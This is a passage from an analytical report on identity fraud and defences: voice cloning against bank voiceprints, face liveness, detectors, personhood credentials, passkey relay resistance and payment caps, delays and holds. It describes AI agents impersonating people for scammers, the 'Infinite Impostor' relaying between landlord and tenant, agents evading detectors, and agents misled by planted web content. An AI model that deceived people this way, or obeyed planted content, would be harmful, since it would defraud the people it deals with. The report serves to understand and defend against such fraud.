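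Liu and colleagues also argue that the cost of solving these puzzles would ruin attackers. GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run, or about $390 per solved puzzle if it attempted the smaller set of 135, as its scores suggest. But Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2 percent for $6.50, or at most about $1.50 each. A worker paid $2 an hour could solve one for less than two cents, so even a puzzle that stopped every machine would cost an attacker who can hire people only about two cents to get past.

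### Matching a voice

A CAPTCHA asks whether the visitor is a person, while voice recognition asks whether the caller is a particular person. The bank stores a summary of how the customer speaks, and its software looks for the same patterns in a short sample of speech, as KQED, a public broadcaster, explains. The comparison produces a score, and the caller passes if the score reaches a threshold t. Two error rates describe the result:

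false match rate = P(score ≥ t, if the caller is an impostor)

false non-match rate = P(score < t, if the caller is the customer)

Raising t rejects more impostors but also more customers. Temoshok and colleagues require any biometric check, meaning one based on a person's body or behaviour, to have a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 for every demographic group. They recommend a false non-match rate below 5 percent.

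The first figure applies to strangers who don't try to imitate anyone. A good clone scores about as high as the customer, so a threshold that admits the customer also admits the clone. If a system turns away 5 percent of genuine attempts, a clone that perfectly copied everything the software measures would pass 95 percent of the time. A stricter threshold would reject the customer and that clone equally often.

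Banks adopted voice checks partly because stolen data had weakened questions about personal details. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, told KQED that Social Security numbers, addresses and phone numbers were all readily available. But in 2023 the reporter Joseph Cox got into his Lloyds Bank account with an AI copy of his voice, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. He made the copy from five minutes of speech with a free service from ElevenLabs, and could then see his balances and a list of recent transactions. A thief could use such a list to answer a bank's questions about recent activity.

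In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints and that it was "crazy" to still accept them (Fortune, 2025). Guidelines published that month by Temoshok and colleagues forbid voice comparison for signing in, though banks need not follow them. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reported that banks were reconsidering how far to rely on biometrics, but *Scam of the day* (2026), a post on the fraud blog Scamicide, said in February that many banks still offered voice verification and called it safe.

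A bank could still use the software to ask for more proof when the match is poor. This would catch a thief who hadn't bothered to clone the customer, but a good match shouldn't be enough to open the account.

### Matching a face

Temoshok and colleagues allow face recognition, but only together with a physical device, such as the customer's phone. They also require a liveness test, which checks that the camera is pointed at a living face and not a photograph, a mask or a screen. They recommend that fewer than 7 percent of such imitations get through in testing.

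That limit leaves a determined impostor a fair chance, because the rules allow ten failures in a row before the system has to impose a delay. If each try had a 7 percent chance of success and the tries were independent, an impostor would get in within ten tries about half the time. The real chance is probably lower, since a mask that fails once is likely to fail again, but the risk is still a reason to require the phone as well as the face.

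A thief can also skip the camera with an injection attack, which feeds generated video directly into the software as though a camera had recorded it. The defence is to confirm that the pictures come from a known camera on a device the thief hasn't altered. Temoshok and colleagues recommend doing the face comparison on the customer's own device, because a central system can be attacked on a larger scale. A selfie check that accepts video from any laptop is much weaker, since the thief controls the laptop. It is also a weak way to prove a new customer's identity against a passport photograph, because AI can now produce documents that pass automated checks, according to Zafar and colleagues.

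Faces and voices aren't secret, and a thief may be able to get the owner to supply good recordings. Zafar and colleagues describe a false recruiter who invites people to an "AI-based video interview", where the applicant looks into the camera and talks at length. The thief can then use the recording to imitate the applicant. Many real employers use such interviews, so the request wouldn't seem strange.

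### Can detection keep up?

Human listeners are little help in detecting software callers, because they call most voices artificial. Based on figures from the survey by Heiding and colleagues, a listener's judgment that a voice is artificial multiplies the odds that the caller is software by between 0.9 and 1.3, which is almost no evidence.

Detection software may notice things that people can't. McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous detection of fraud and AI agents. A check that runs throughout a call could catch a thief who takes over after a customer has passed the opening questions.

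Zafar and colleagues argue that software for detecting AI output must lose in the long run. Detectors look for flaws in a generator's output, such as odd lighting in a video or unnatural regularities in text. These flaws are specific to particular models and disappear as models improve, so detectors trained on one generation of models do worse on the next. A detector has to work against every generator, including future ones, while an attacker only has to get past the detectors now in use. Watermarks, which developers add to AI output so that software can recognise it, don't help against a criminal whose generator adds none. Zafar and colleagues argue that checks on typing rhythm and mouse movement will also lose, because agents can learn to reproduce human irregularity.

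This argument is strong against a detector that only listens, but weaker against a live challenge, in which the verifier asks the caller to do something that synthesis software handles badly, such as passing a hand in front of the face or whistling a tune. Motoyama and colleagues observed in 2010 that in most security contests the attacker produces new material and the defender has the harder job of recognising it. A CAPTCHA reverses the roles because the website can invent a new puzzle that the attacker has to solve, and a live challenge gives the verifier the same advantage.

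Two research systems, GOTCHA for video and PITCH for phone calls, use challenges of this kind. Both date from 2024 or earlier and were tested against the cloning software of the time, so the results don't show how well they work against current models. CAPTCHAs suggest that a challenge works until models acquire the skill it tests. Someone used to have to write a new solver for each puzzle, but a general model may improve at many challenges at once without anyone working on a particular one.

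Verifiers also need to know when a challenge has stopped working. Motoyama and colleagues noted that a website could detect a solver because it changed the overall success rate on the site's puzzles. A bank that receives a few calls from cloned voices a week would see no such change, and might learn of the failure only when customers reported missing money.

Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would have missed the thefts from Clorox, MGM and Odido, because the evidence suggests the callers in all three were human. It would also flag some innocent people, such as customers who use a voice synthesiser because of a disability.

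### A credential for being human

Another approach is to check each person once and issue a personhood credential, digital proof that the holder is human. Zafar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Adler and colleagues in which a network of issuers hands out the credentials. The holder presents one through a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that here shows a website that the visitor has a valid credential without revealing anything else, including who the visitor is. Issuers also have to stop people from collecting many credentials, because a thief could use them to equip a thousand agents.

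The best-known working system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Altman co-founded. It scans a person's irises and issues a credential stating that the holder is a unique human. Altman therefore has an interest in replacements for voiceprints, but the evidence against them doesn't depend on his word.

Zafar and colleagues consider the proposal by Adler and colleagues sophisticated and acknowledge that it addresses the usual worries about biometric registries. They argue that centralisation, exclusion and surveillance would remain problems however good the engineering was.

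They argue that promising nobody will hold two credentials leads to centralisation, because it requires a single registry, or several that share enough data to spot duplicates, and that shared data would identify people. They add that data protection authorities and courts in several countries have responded to proof-of-humanity schemes with bans, deletion orders and investigations. But limiting attackers doesn't require perfect uniqueness. If ten separate issuers each allowed one credential per person, a gang of 50 could hold at most 500. That is ten times as many as under a single registry, but it is still a limit, whereas there is no limit on software callers without credentials.

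Exclusion is a harder problem to solve. Some people can't provide a usable iris scan or fingerprint, and others refuse for religious or cultural reasons. As more services require the credential, these people lose access to more of ordinary life. An issuer can offer them another way to get the credential, but thieves will use whichever way is easiest, as they do with account recovery. If the issuer makes the alternative strict to keep thieves out, it will still exclude some people.

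Zafar and colleagues accept that zero-knowledge proofs can limit what each check reveals. Their surveillance objection is that identifiable organisations would run the system, and that a government could change the rules once everybody depended on it. Cryptography can't refute this because it is a forecast about politics. How much weight the objection deserves depends on how a country already treats phone numbers and identity cards, which can also link a person's activities.

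Credential holders might also sell access. People already solve CAPTCHAs for strangers and forward stolen money through their own bank accounts, and some would presumably rent out proof that they are human. Each credential would still work for only as many accounts or calls as the rules allowed, so the number of people willing to rent theirs out would limit a gang, as the number of money mules does now. The price would probably be much higher than a fifth of a cent, because holders would risk losing a credential they needed themselves.

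### The wrong human, and the right machine

Suppose that somebody built a test that every human passed and every machine failed. A bank that relied on it would make these decisions:

| Who makes the request | Result of the test | Should the bank agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The account holder, acting freely | Pass | Yes |
| A thief's AI agent | Fail | No |
| A thief, or somebody the thief hired | Pass | No |
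| The account holder, on a scam caller's instructions | Pass | No |
| The account holder's own AI agent | Fail | Yes |

The test would give the wrong result in three of the five cases. Adding a perfect face match would stop the hired impostor, but it would not stop a caller who persuades the account holder to cooperate. The fingerprint check in a banking app has the same weakness.

The case in the last row is becoming more common as people send agents to shop, book and fill in forms for them. Song and colleagues note that these agents run into CAPTCHAs at registration, sign-in and checkout. Liu and colleagues want machine success rates close to zero, which would block customers' agents as well as criminals'. A criminal could then pay a worker two cents to solve the puzzle, while a customer would have to stop and solve it themselves.

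A service could instead check whether the account holder authorised this agent to do this task. The customer would register the agent and give it its own key, which might allow grocery orders up to $100 a week. The customer could cancel the key at any time and would not have to share a password with the agent. The service could then accept agents openly and refuse any that had no key or exceeded their limits.

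With registration, a caller who can talk someone into approving a sign-in may also talk them into registering the thief's agent. A thief who can't fool the customer might try to fool the customer's legitimate agent instead. Song and colleagues cite research in which pop-ups and planted web content misled agents.

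## Which sign-in methods hold when the user has been deceived?

A persuasive caller can get an account holder to read out a code, press a finger on a sensor or pass a test for being human. Passkeys and hardware security keys stop the caller from relaying the sign-in, even when the account holder believes the caller completely. But callers can ask for other things, and whether that works depends on how the service has set up the rest of the account.

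### A key for one address

A passkey is a pair of linked numbers, a private key that makes signatures and a public key that others can use to check them. The account holder keeps the private key on a phone, a laptop or a security key (a small device that plugs into a computer or is tapped against a phone). The website keeps only the public key.

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, sets out how browsers, devices and websites use these keys. Registration happens once for each key:

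1. The website sends the browser a random number, called a challenge, along with its own domain name and a list of the signature algorithms it accepts.
2. The device asks the person to approve, usually with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
3. The device creates a key pair for that domain and keeps the private key.
4. The browser sends the public key to the website, which stores it with the account.

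At each sign-in the website sends a fresh challenge. The browser tells the device which domain is asking, the device finds the key it made for that domain, and the person approves. The device then produces a signature, s:

s = Sign(private key, D ‖ SHA-256(C))

D includes a fingerprint of the domain name the key belongs to. C includes the challenge and the full address of the page that made the request. SHA-256 reduces C to 32 bytes, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The website checks s with the public key, then checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the address is its own.

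The challenge should be at least 16 bytes long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, so a recorded signature won't match a later challenge. The fingerprint or face scan never leaves the device. A thief who copies the website's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to sign anything.

Browsers let a page use a passkey only if it was made for the page's own domain or a parent domain. A bank's login page can use a passkey made for the bank's main domain, but a page at a look-alike domain can't. A company with several domains can now use one passkey across them, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. The company publishes the list of domains on its own site, so a thief can't add one.

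### Following a relay to the point where it fails

Suppose a caller has persuaded a bank customer to open a fake page. The thief opens the bank's real sign-in page at the same time, and the bank sends the thief's browser a challenge. The thief's software passes the challenge to the fake page, which has to get the customer's device to sign it.

If the fake page asks for the customer's passkey for the bank, the browser refuses because the page isn't at the bank's domain. If it asks for a passkey for its own domain, the device has none. The thief could get the customer to register a new passkey at the fake page and sign with that, but the bank doesn't have the matching public key and would reject the signature. Even if a faulty device signed with the right key, the signed data would include the fake page's address, and W3C requires websites to reject unexpected addresses. Changing the address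 afterwards would invalidate the signature.

The device never displays the signature, so the customer can't read it aloud to the thief. The customer also doesn't have to notice that the web address is wrong. The challenge can stay valid for about ten minutes without making a relay attack easier.

A relay attack against a passkey fails however little each call costs. Herley's condition for a profitable attack is p × G > c, where p is the chance of success, G is the gain and c is the cost. For this attack p is zero, so making more calls doesn't help.

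People can sign in on a computer by scanning a QR code with the phone that holds their passkey, but a thief could copy a bank's genuine QR code onto a fake page. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require a radio signal between the two devices with a range of at most 240 metres, the most they expect from Bluetooth. A thief in another country is out of range, but one in the same building might not be.

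Passkeys also rely on the web's certificate system, which verifies that a server belongs to a domain. A thief who fraudulently obtained a certificate for the bank's own domain and diverted the customer's traffic could run a relay that the browser would accept. Channel binding prevents this by tying the signature to one encrypted connection. Browsers once supported a form of it called Token Binding, but most major browser makers dropped it, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Temoshok and colleagues consider channel binding more secure than the domain-based method passkeys use, but accept both as phishing-resistant. The weakness matters little for the frauds described here because a telephone caller can't normally obtain a false certificate.

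### Three deceived employees at Cloudflare

In July 2022, attackers sent text messages to at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet security company, according to Cloudflare's *The (hard) key to stop phishing* (2022). The messages arrived within a minute and linked to a copy of the company's Okta sign-in page, at an address registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page forwarded whatever an employee typed over Telegram, a messaging service, so the attackers could enter it at the real site.

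Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on the phishing page, which then asked for a passcode. Cloudflare had replaced passcodes with security keys, so they had none to give. The attackers tried to sign in with the stolen passwords and failed. At Odido, where sign-in ended with a code, attackers needed to deceive only one employee to get in.

Cloudflare's security team also reacted quickly, learning of the messages within a minute, blocking the address after three minutes and warning everyone after nine. But the attackers' server stayed up for 37 minutes, long enough for them to use many relayed passcodes. If every employee had the same 4 percent chance of falling for the page, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one person in a group of 76 would do so.

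This is one attack, described by a company that sells security products. By its own count, Cloudflare had no successful account takeovers between introducing the keys and August 2022. Still, the case matches what we would expect from the keys' design, and it is more informative than the two attempts on security keys in Google's targeted sample because the attackers are known to have had working passwords.

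### Five billion passkeys

About 5 billion passkeys were in use by May 2026 (FIDO Alliance, *The State of Passkeys 2026*, 2026), up from 3 billion in autumn 2025 (Mobile ID World, *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use*). In an April survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75 percent had set up a passkey on at least one account. Among 1,400 managers at organisations with 500 or more employees, 68 percent said their organisation was deploying or piloting passkeys for staff.

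The FIDO Alliance exists partly to promote passkeys, and it surveyed people online, so its results may overstate how common passkeys are. One person can hold dozens of passkeys, so 5 billion passkeys could belong to far fewer people.

Passkeys seem to reduce the number of people who need help signing in. Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025) reports that the companies that supplied data for the FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index 2025* (2025), including Amazon, Google and PayPal, had up to 81 percent fewer login-related help-desk incidents. Even a smaller drop would help against impostors, because help-desk staff with fewer genuine requests can spend longer checking each one.

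Good figures on stolen accounts are harder to find. A third of the consumers in the 2026 survey had suffered an account compromise or received notice of a data breach, but that figure combines two different events and doesn't separate passkey users from others. The FBI's account-takeover totals don't separate them either. The case for passkeys therefore rests mainly on how they work, with support from a few well-documented attacks.

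### When a weaker method is still available

Most services that offer passkeys still accept other sign-in methods. The FIDO Alliance reports that passwords remain in wide use alongside passkeys, and Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication* describes the same pattern in workplaces. A thief can avoid the passkey by starting a sign-in at the real site, choosing "try another way", requesting a text-message code and having a caller ask the account holder for it.

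Some sites also reveal which accounts are easiest to attack. If a site asks for a passkey after one username and a password after another, a program can sort a list of usernames and pass the ones without passkeys to software that phones their owners. W3C suggests that sites hide the difference, for example by returning imaginary key identifiers for accounts that have no passkey.

The remedy is to remove the weaker methods from any account that has a passkey. W3C recommends encouraging people to register several keys so that losing one doesn't lock them out. A service can meet NIST's middle security level and still accept text-message codes, but some services require passkeys for their riskiest operations. According to PPC Land, Google Ads has required one since 15 July 2026 for changes such as giving another user access to an account.

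### Adding the thief's key

A caller can also help a thief to register a passkey of their own, as in the attacks on Microsoft's Entra that Okta described.

The NIST rule on adding sign-in methods would have stopped the caller to Clorox, but it is weaker against a thief who relays a code. A password with a text-message code meets NIST's middle level of assurance, and so does an ordinary synced passkey. The thief could therefore satisfy the rule during a few minutes of access and add a passkey that keeps working afterward.

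A stricter service would accept a new passkey only from someone who had signed in with an existing one. The first passkey would still be the weak point, because the account has nothing stronger to check it against. The new version of the web standard lets a site create a passkey in the background after a password sign-in, if the person has already agreed to it. This should spread passkeys faster than pop-up requests do and leave phone scammers fewer accounts without one. It also makes it more important to know who is signed in when the passkey is created.

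To add a key on a second device, the account holder may have to copy a code from one screen to the other. The code must expire within ten minutes and work only once. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could trick someone into using the attacker's code or giving up their own. They consider a QR code from a signed-in page more robust than a typed code, because the QR code usually contains the real site's address. As with account recovery, the service must notify the account holder, but a caller could give a false explanation for that notice too.

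### Approving the thief's app or device

Many services let an outside application use an account on the owner's behalf, such as a calendar program that reads email for invitations. The owner signs in at the real site and clicks "allow", and the application receives an access token, which it uses to reach the account from then on. A caller can pass off a thief's application as a security tool and talk the owner through approving it. A passkey does not prevent this, because it checks the site's address and the owner is signing in at the real site.

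Television sign-ins can fail in the same way. Some services let people connect a television by typing the short code on its screen into a phone, and a caller can give them a code from the thief's device instead. The account holder is again on the genuine site.

Temoshok and colleagues warn that an access token, and the refresh token that renews it, may remain valid long after the owner's session ends. Signing out may therefore not lock out a thief who has them. Employers can limit consent by letting staff connect only applications that an administrator has approved, and can switch off sign-in by code where nobody needs it. Services can restrict what each token gives access to and how long it lasts.

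Google Ads began requiring a passkey to create new refresh tokens through its API on 5 August 2026, PPC Land reports. This stops a thief who has only a password and a relayed code, but not a caller who persuades the account holder to approve the application, because the account holder has the passkey.

### Taking control of the screen

The fake page in the Cloudflare attack also started a download that contained AnyDesk, a remote-control program. Cloudflare thinks this may have been an error in the attackers' setup, and believes its security software would have blocked the installation. On a computer without such protection, an attacker would have been able to get around the security key by opening the real site in the victim's browser and telling the victim by phone to touch the key.

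Screen sharing gives the thief less, because a passkey shows nothing worth copying, but it can reveal text messages, recovery codes and account balances.

Employers can block remote-control programs on the computers they manage, but home computers usually have nobody to do this. The web standard can't help, because W3C defines a successful sign-in as proof of the registered person's "presence and consent", and a deceived person who touches the key appears to give both. For a software caller that can stay on the line long enough to guide someone through installing such a program, remote control would probably be the most useful way around a passkey, at least until banks and operating systems restrict what people can do during remote sessions.

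### Stealing the session afterwards

A thief who copies the session token that a website issues after sign-in, as in the Microsoft 365 thefts, can usually keep using the account from another computer. If the relayed sign-in fails, the website issues no token, so the thief needs another method, such as malicious software that a caller has persuaded the victim to install.

The proposed remedy is to tie the session to the device. The browser holds a secret in protected storage and repeatedly proves that it has the secret, so a copied token isn't enough on another machine. In July 2025 Temoshok and colleagues called the specification for this, device bound session credentials, "emerging". They also recommend that ordinary session tokens not survive a browser restart, which limits how long a stolen token is useful. Neither measure stops a thief who operates the victim's own computer, because the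 session is then on the right device.

### Synced keys and keys that stay put

A synced passkey is encrypted and copied to a cloud account, so it is available on all of its owner's devices. A device-bound passkey never leaves the hardware that created it. Businesses mostly choose device-bound passkeys and consumers mostly choose synced ones, according to Biometric Update.

| | Synced passkey | Device-bound passkey |
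|---|---|---|
| Loss of a phone | Owner restores the key from the cloud | Owner loses every key on the phone |
| What a caller might go after | The cloud account and its recovery process | The help desk that replaces lost keys |
| Highest NIST level | Middle | Top |

Both kinds refuse to sign for a fake site. They differ in what happens if a thief takes over the cloud account. Temoshok and colleagues require that account to have protection equivalent to their middle level, which a password and a relayed code can satisfy. They recommend encrypting the keys with a secret that only the user controls, but a caller can ask the user for that secret too. Some providers also let people share passkeys with friends and family, and not all of them require the two devices to be close together. A caller could present sharing as a way of "moving your account to safety".

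Temoshok and colleagues bar synced keys from the top level because their owners can copy them. But for public websites, they advise agencies not to reject synced keys or require proof of a device's make and capabilities. Requiring that proof would push people towards text-message codes. This advice is sensible because most consumers who give up on a security key will fall back on something that a fraudulent caller can relay.

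Losing a phone is a much bigger problem if its keys are device-bound. Someone with keys for 40 sites on one phone and no other way to sign in would have to recover 40 accounts, and an impostor could also attempt each recovery. The data a device sends shows whether a passkey can ever be backed up, so a website can urge people with a single device-bound key to add another.

Giving each employee a second key substantially reduces lockouts. If 10,000 employees each had one key and a 5 percent chance of losing it in a year, the help desk would handle about 500 replacements for locked-out staff. With two keys each, it would handle about 25, assuming employees lost them independently and nobody replaced the first. Real losses aren't independent, since a stolen bag may contain both keys. A second key also adds expense, so it suits employers better than the general public.

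### The mathematics underneath

A passkey protects an account only if nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. W3C's sample code accepts keys for three signature algorithms, EdDSA, ES256 and RS256. Each relies on a mathematical problem that makes it impractical to derive the private key from the public key. An attacker who could derive it would be able to sign in without contacting the account holder.

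In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company's tests of unreleased AI models had exposed flaws in cryptographic techniques now in use online. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the techniques. The companies told the US government about them, kept back the details of how they found them and said the public faced no immediate threat.

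The statement names no algorithms, so readers can't tell from it whether the findings affect passkeys. According to the statement, the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms that use different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, a change that had been several years away. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft had backed the US government's call for everyone to switch sooner.

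The web standard can accommodate new signature algorithms because each site lists the ones it accepts at registration. But an existing passkey can't change its algorithm, so switching would require people to register a new key at each site. Browsers might handle much of this in the background. Where they didn't, millions of people would receive genuine requests to replace a passkey, making it easier to believe the callers who already pose as IT staff setting up passkeys.

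## How can systems limit the loss when a deception succeeds?

A bank customer can sign in at the real site with a passkey, pass every sign-in check, and still send their savings to a "safe account" because a caller has convinced them that thieves are inside the bank. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*, victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8 percent of the scams reported there in the first half of 2026. Stronger sign-in could push that share up, because thieves who can't get into an account have to trick its owner into sending the money.

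### Judging the action instead of the person

Zafar and colleagues want services to stop treating identity as the main defence. Most services verify a person first and watch for odd behaviour afterwards. Under their "suspect-by-default" approach, a service would judge each action by the harm it could do and by how it compares with normal activity across the whole service, and would treat identity only as weak evidence.

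On an online marketplace, for example, a gang's agents could open a thousand seller accounts that each pass the identity checks. But the listings would resemble one another, sales would repeatedly stop after the buyer paid a deposit, and the accounts would deal mainly with each other. The marketplace could delay those listings or limit their payments without deciding whether any seller was a person.

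This sounds like the detection software that they expect attackers to defeat. They reply that the attacker's task is harder here, since imitating one customer takes data about only that customer, while hiding a thousand fake sellers takes activity that matches a whole population. The reply works for large fleets but less well for a gang with three accounts, and they concede that a single fake seller may look like any honest one. The service also needs a baseline of normal activity, and the data used to build it may already include fake accounts.

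Four proposed devices would limit the damage when a deception succeeds, whoever is involved. The hardest test is the Infinite Impostor, a hidden agent that stands between a landlord and a tenant. The table shows what each device does in that case.

| Device | How it works | Effect on the relaying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The platform holds a payment until something happens in the real world, such as the handover of keys | It can't collect the deposit just by passing messages |
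| Privileges earned over time | New accounts can't make large transactions or see sensitive data until they have a record | Little, because it exploits trust that already exists |
| Caps | Each interaction has a maximum payment or disclosure | It gets a limited amount from each pair |
| Delays | Large transfers and changes of permission take effect after a wait | The two people have time to speak directly and find it out |

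None of these measures reveals the agent. Escrow and caps protect only the payments that go through the platform, and the agent can ask the tenant to pay by bank transfer. The platform also cannot take back a photograph of a passport once the tenant has sent it.

### What a cap limits

A cap limits what each victim loses, but the total also depends on the number of victims. Suppose one scam call in 100 succeeds and the bank caps transfers to a new payee at $100. At the prices given earlier, a call costs 38.5 cents with ViKing and $1.82 with a person paid $20 an hour.

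| | Calls | Victims | Loss per victim | Total loss | Cost of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People calling, no cap | 20,000 | 200 | $5,000 | $1,000,000 | $36,400 |
| People calling, $100 cap | 20,000 | 200 | $100 | $20,000 | $36,400 |
| Software calling, $100 cap | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $100 | $1,000,000 | $385,000 |

Human callers would give up, because each call now costs $1.82 and brings in $1 on average. Software would still make a profit, and by calling 50 times as many people it could bring the total loss back to its original level. The bank would have to lower the cap below $38.50 to make the software's calls unprofitable.

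Thieves also have to pay to get the money out, so the bank can set a higher cap and still make the fraud unprofitable. With the money-mule costs assumed earlier, a software caller needs at least $209 from each victim, so the $100 cap would work. It wouldn't work for gift cards, which need no mule. Caps are therefore most useful on payments that are expensive to cash out.

British figures show fraud moving towards smaller sums. Payment Expert (2026) reports that confirmed cases rose 11 percent in 2025 to a record 4.06 million, while losses from unauthorised payments, mostly on cards, fell 5 percent to £703.4 million. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor* (2026) found that fraud in payments people start from another company's app became more frequent but smaller in early 2026, averaging £676. Neither report attributes the change to software callers, but caps would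 encourage the same shift.

### What a delay needs

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modelled defences that only slow an intruder down. They work if somebody notices the intruder in the meantime. If detection happens at a constant rate λ, an attack that takes time t escapes notice with probability

e^(−λt)

Lohn meant the formula for computer networks, but it also fits a bank that holds a suspicious payment. In the bank's case, λ is the average number of warnings per day that reach the victim from outside the scam and convince them. These rates are invented.

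| Convincing warnings per day | Scams stopped by a 24-hour hold | Scams stopped by a 72-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 26% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A delay with no warning only postpones the loss. An agent can also lower λ during the wait by messaging the victim every few hours, asking for secrecy and explaining away whatever the bank says.

Some scam victims don't believe a warning even from the police. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who still believe a scam after officers have spoken to them. They had issued 18 orders by the end of June 2026. Warnings succeed more often than they fail. In the first half of 2026, the police and banks texted more than 9,180 victims, which the Singapore Police Force estimates prevented S$99.5 million in losses.

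### Holding the money in Singapore and Britain

Singapore's seven largest retail banks began limiting rapid withdrawals on 15 October 2025. The rule, set out in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025*, applies to accounts holding at least S$50,000 (about US$39,000). If a transfer would bring withdrawals over the past 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank rejects it or holds it for 24 hours, and does the same with later transfers.

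Customers can't opt out of the safeguards against rapid account draining, according to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, so a caller can't talk them into switching the protection off. However, the banks' *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) explain that the customer gets a notice through the channel used for the payment, and that a held payment goes ahead automatically after 24 hours if a deceived customer does nothing.

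Singapore's scam losses fell from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, but the holds probably explain little of this. Losses for all of 2025 were S$913.1 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026), so they had already fallen to about S$413 million in the second half of that year. The holds were in place for only the last 11 weeks of that half. Singapore was also closing scammers' phone lines, restricting money mules and pressing online platforms to act.

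The holds cover only personal accounts. Losses to business email compromise nearly tripled to S$57.3 million between the same two half-years, though with only 262 cases, a few large thefts could account for much of the rise. Losses in all other categories combined fell by about a quarter.

Thieves have also begun telling victims to hand over cash, gold and luxury watches in person, which bypasses the banks. But each of these thefts again needs someone willing to risk arrest by collecting the valuables.

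Customers in Singapore can also limit their own losses by using Money Lock to set aside savings that nobody can move online. By June 2026, about 589,000 people had locked nearly S$49 billion, an average of S$83,000 each.

Britain lets banks delay payments based on suspicion instead of a fixed threshold. Banks used to have to complete payments within set times, but regulations from HM Treasury (2024) now let them wait if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a third party has deceived the customer. The limit is 72 hours, according to Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry*. Most customers avoid the wait, but the rule protects only those whose payments look suspicious. Refund rules for victims began in the same month, so Britain's loss figures don't measure the effect of the delays alone.

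Delays can also protect security settings. Singapore's banks make customers wait after raising a transfer limit or changing contact details. Apple's Stolen Device Protection, an iPhone setting, applies when the user is away from familiar places. To change the account password, the user must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass it again. This stops a thief who has the phone and its passcode. A caller deceiving the owner would have to keep them cooperating for an hour, but at ViKing's price that hour of talk costs only $12.70.

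### The cost to honest customers

When a bank holds payments to check for fraud, nearly all the money it delays belongs to customers making genuine payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that scams took £116 of every £1 million that British customers sent through Faster Payments, the main instant-transfer system, in the year to September 2025. If a bank held 1 percent of all payments by value and caught 80 percent of the fraud, it would hold £10,000 of every £1 million. About £93 of that would be going to thieves, and the rest, more than 99 percent, would be genuine.

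Fintech News Singapore describes letters to *The Straits Times* complaining about the new holds. One writer objected to a hold on a transfer to their own account at another bank. The banks replied that they can't see who owns accounts at other banks. They exempt regular bills and standing orders, and say that a threshold below S$50,000 would cause too many false alerts.

That threshold leaves out people with smaller savings. Somebody with S$5,000 can lose all of it without triggering a hold, and 69.5 percent of Singapore's scam cases in early 2026 involved less than that amount. The banks do run other fraud checks on these accounts. Making users earn privileges over time would exclude a different group, honest newcomers, because the system can't yet tell them from fake accounts. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that this approach slows both equally.

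### Showing the payee and asking a second person

A caller can trick a customer into approving a payment by calling it a "cancellation" if the customer can't see what the approval does. European payment rules address this by requiring the approval code for an online payment to be tied to its amount and payee, which is known as dynamic linking. The customer must be able to see both, and the code stops working if either changes. This protects people who don't realise they are paying, but not those who intend to pay because they believe the caller's story.

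In Britain, a service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The largest banks adopted it from 2020, and it soon covered about 90 percent of transfers. Frontier Economics thinks most of the benefit came before 2023, the year the firm's figures begin. British consumers still lost £460 million that year to scams in which they authorised the payment. A scammer can explain away a name that doesn't match, or give the victim the real name of the mule whose account will receive the money.

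Requiring a second person's approval means that the thief has to deceive two people. Lohn gives the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets past n defences, each of which fails with probability p:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If a thief can independently fool each approver one time in ten and makes 100 attempts, success is almost certain against one approver. The chance is 63 percent against two approvers and 10 percent against three. A second approver is therefore less useful than it looks when attempts are easy to make, but each additional approver offsets a tenfold increase in attempts.

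The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. In Lohn's extreme case, an attacker learns from one failure how to defeat a defence, and needs only 2n attempts in total. An agent that remembers every refusal is closer to that case than a human gang is, so logging refused requests matters here as much as at a help desk. The second person should also check the payee's details against the company's own records instead of the first person's account of them.

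Individuals rarely have a second approver, but someone else can receive the warnings. Since early 2026, members of the CPF, Singapore's compulsory savings scheme, have been able to name two trusted people to receive copies of notices about important transactions. These contacts can't block a withdrawal, but they can warn a member who doesn't realize it's a scam.

### Making attackers pay again

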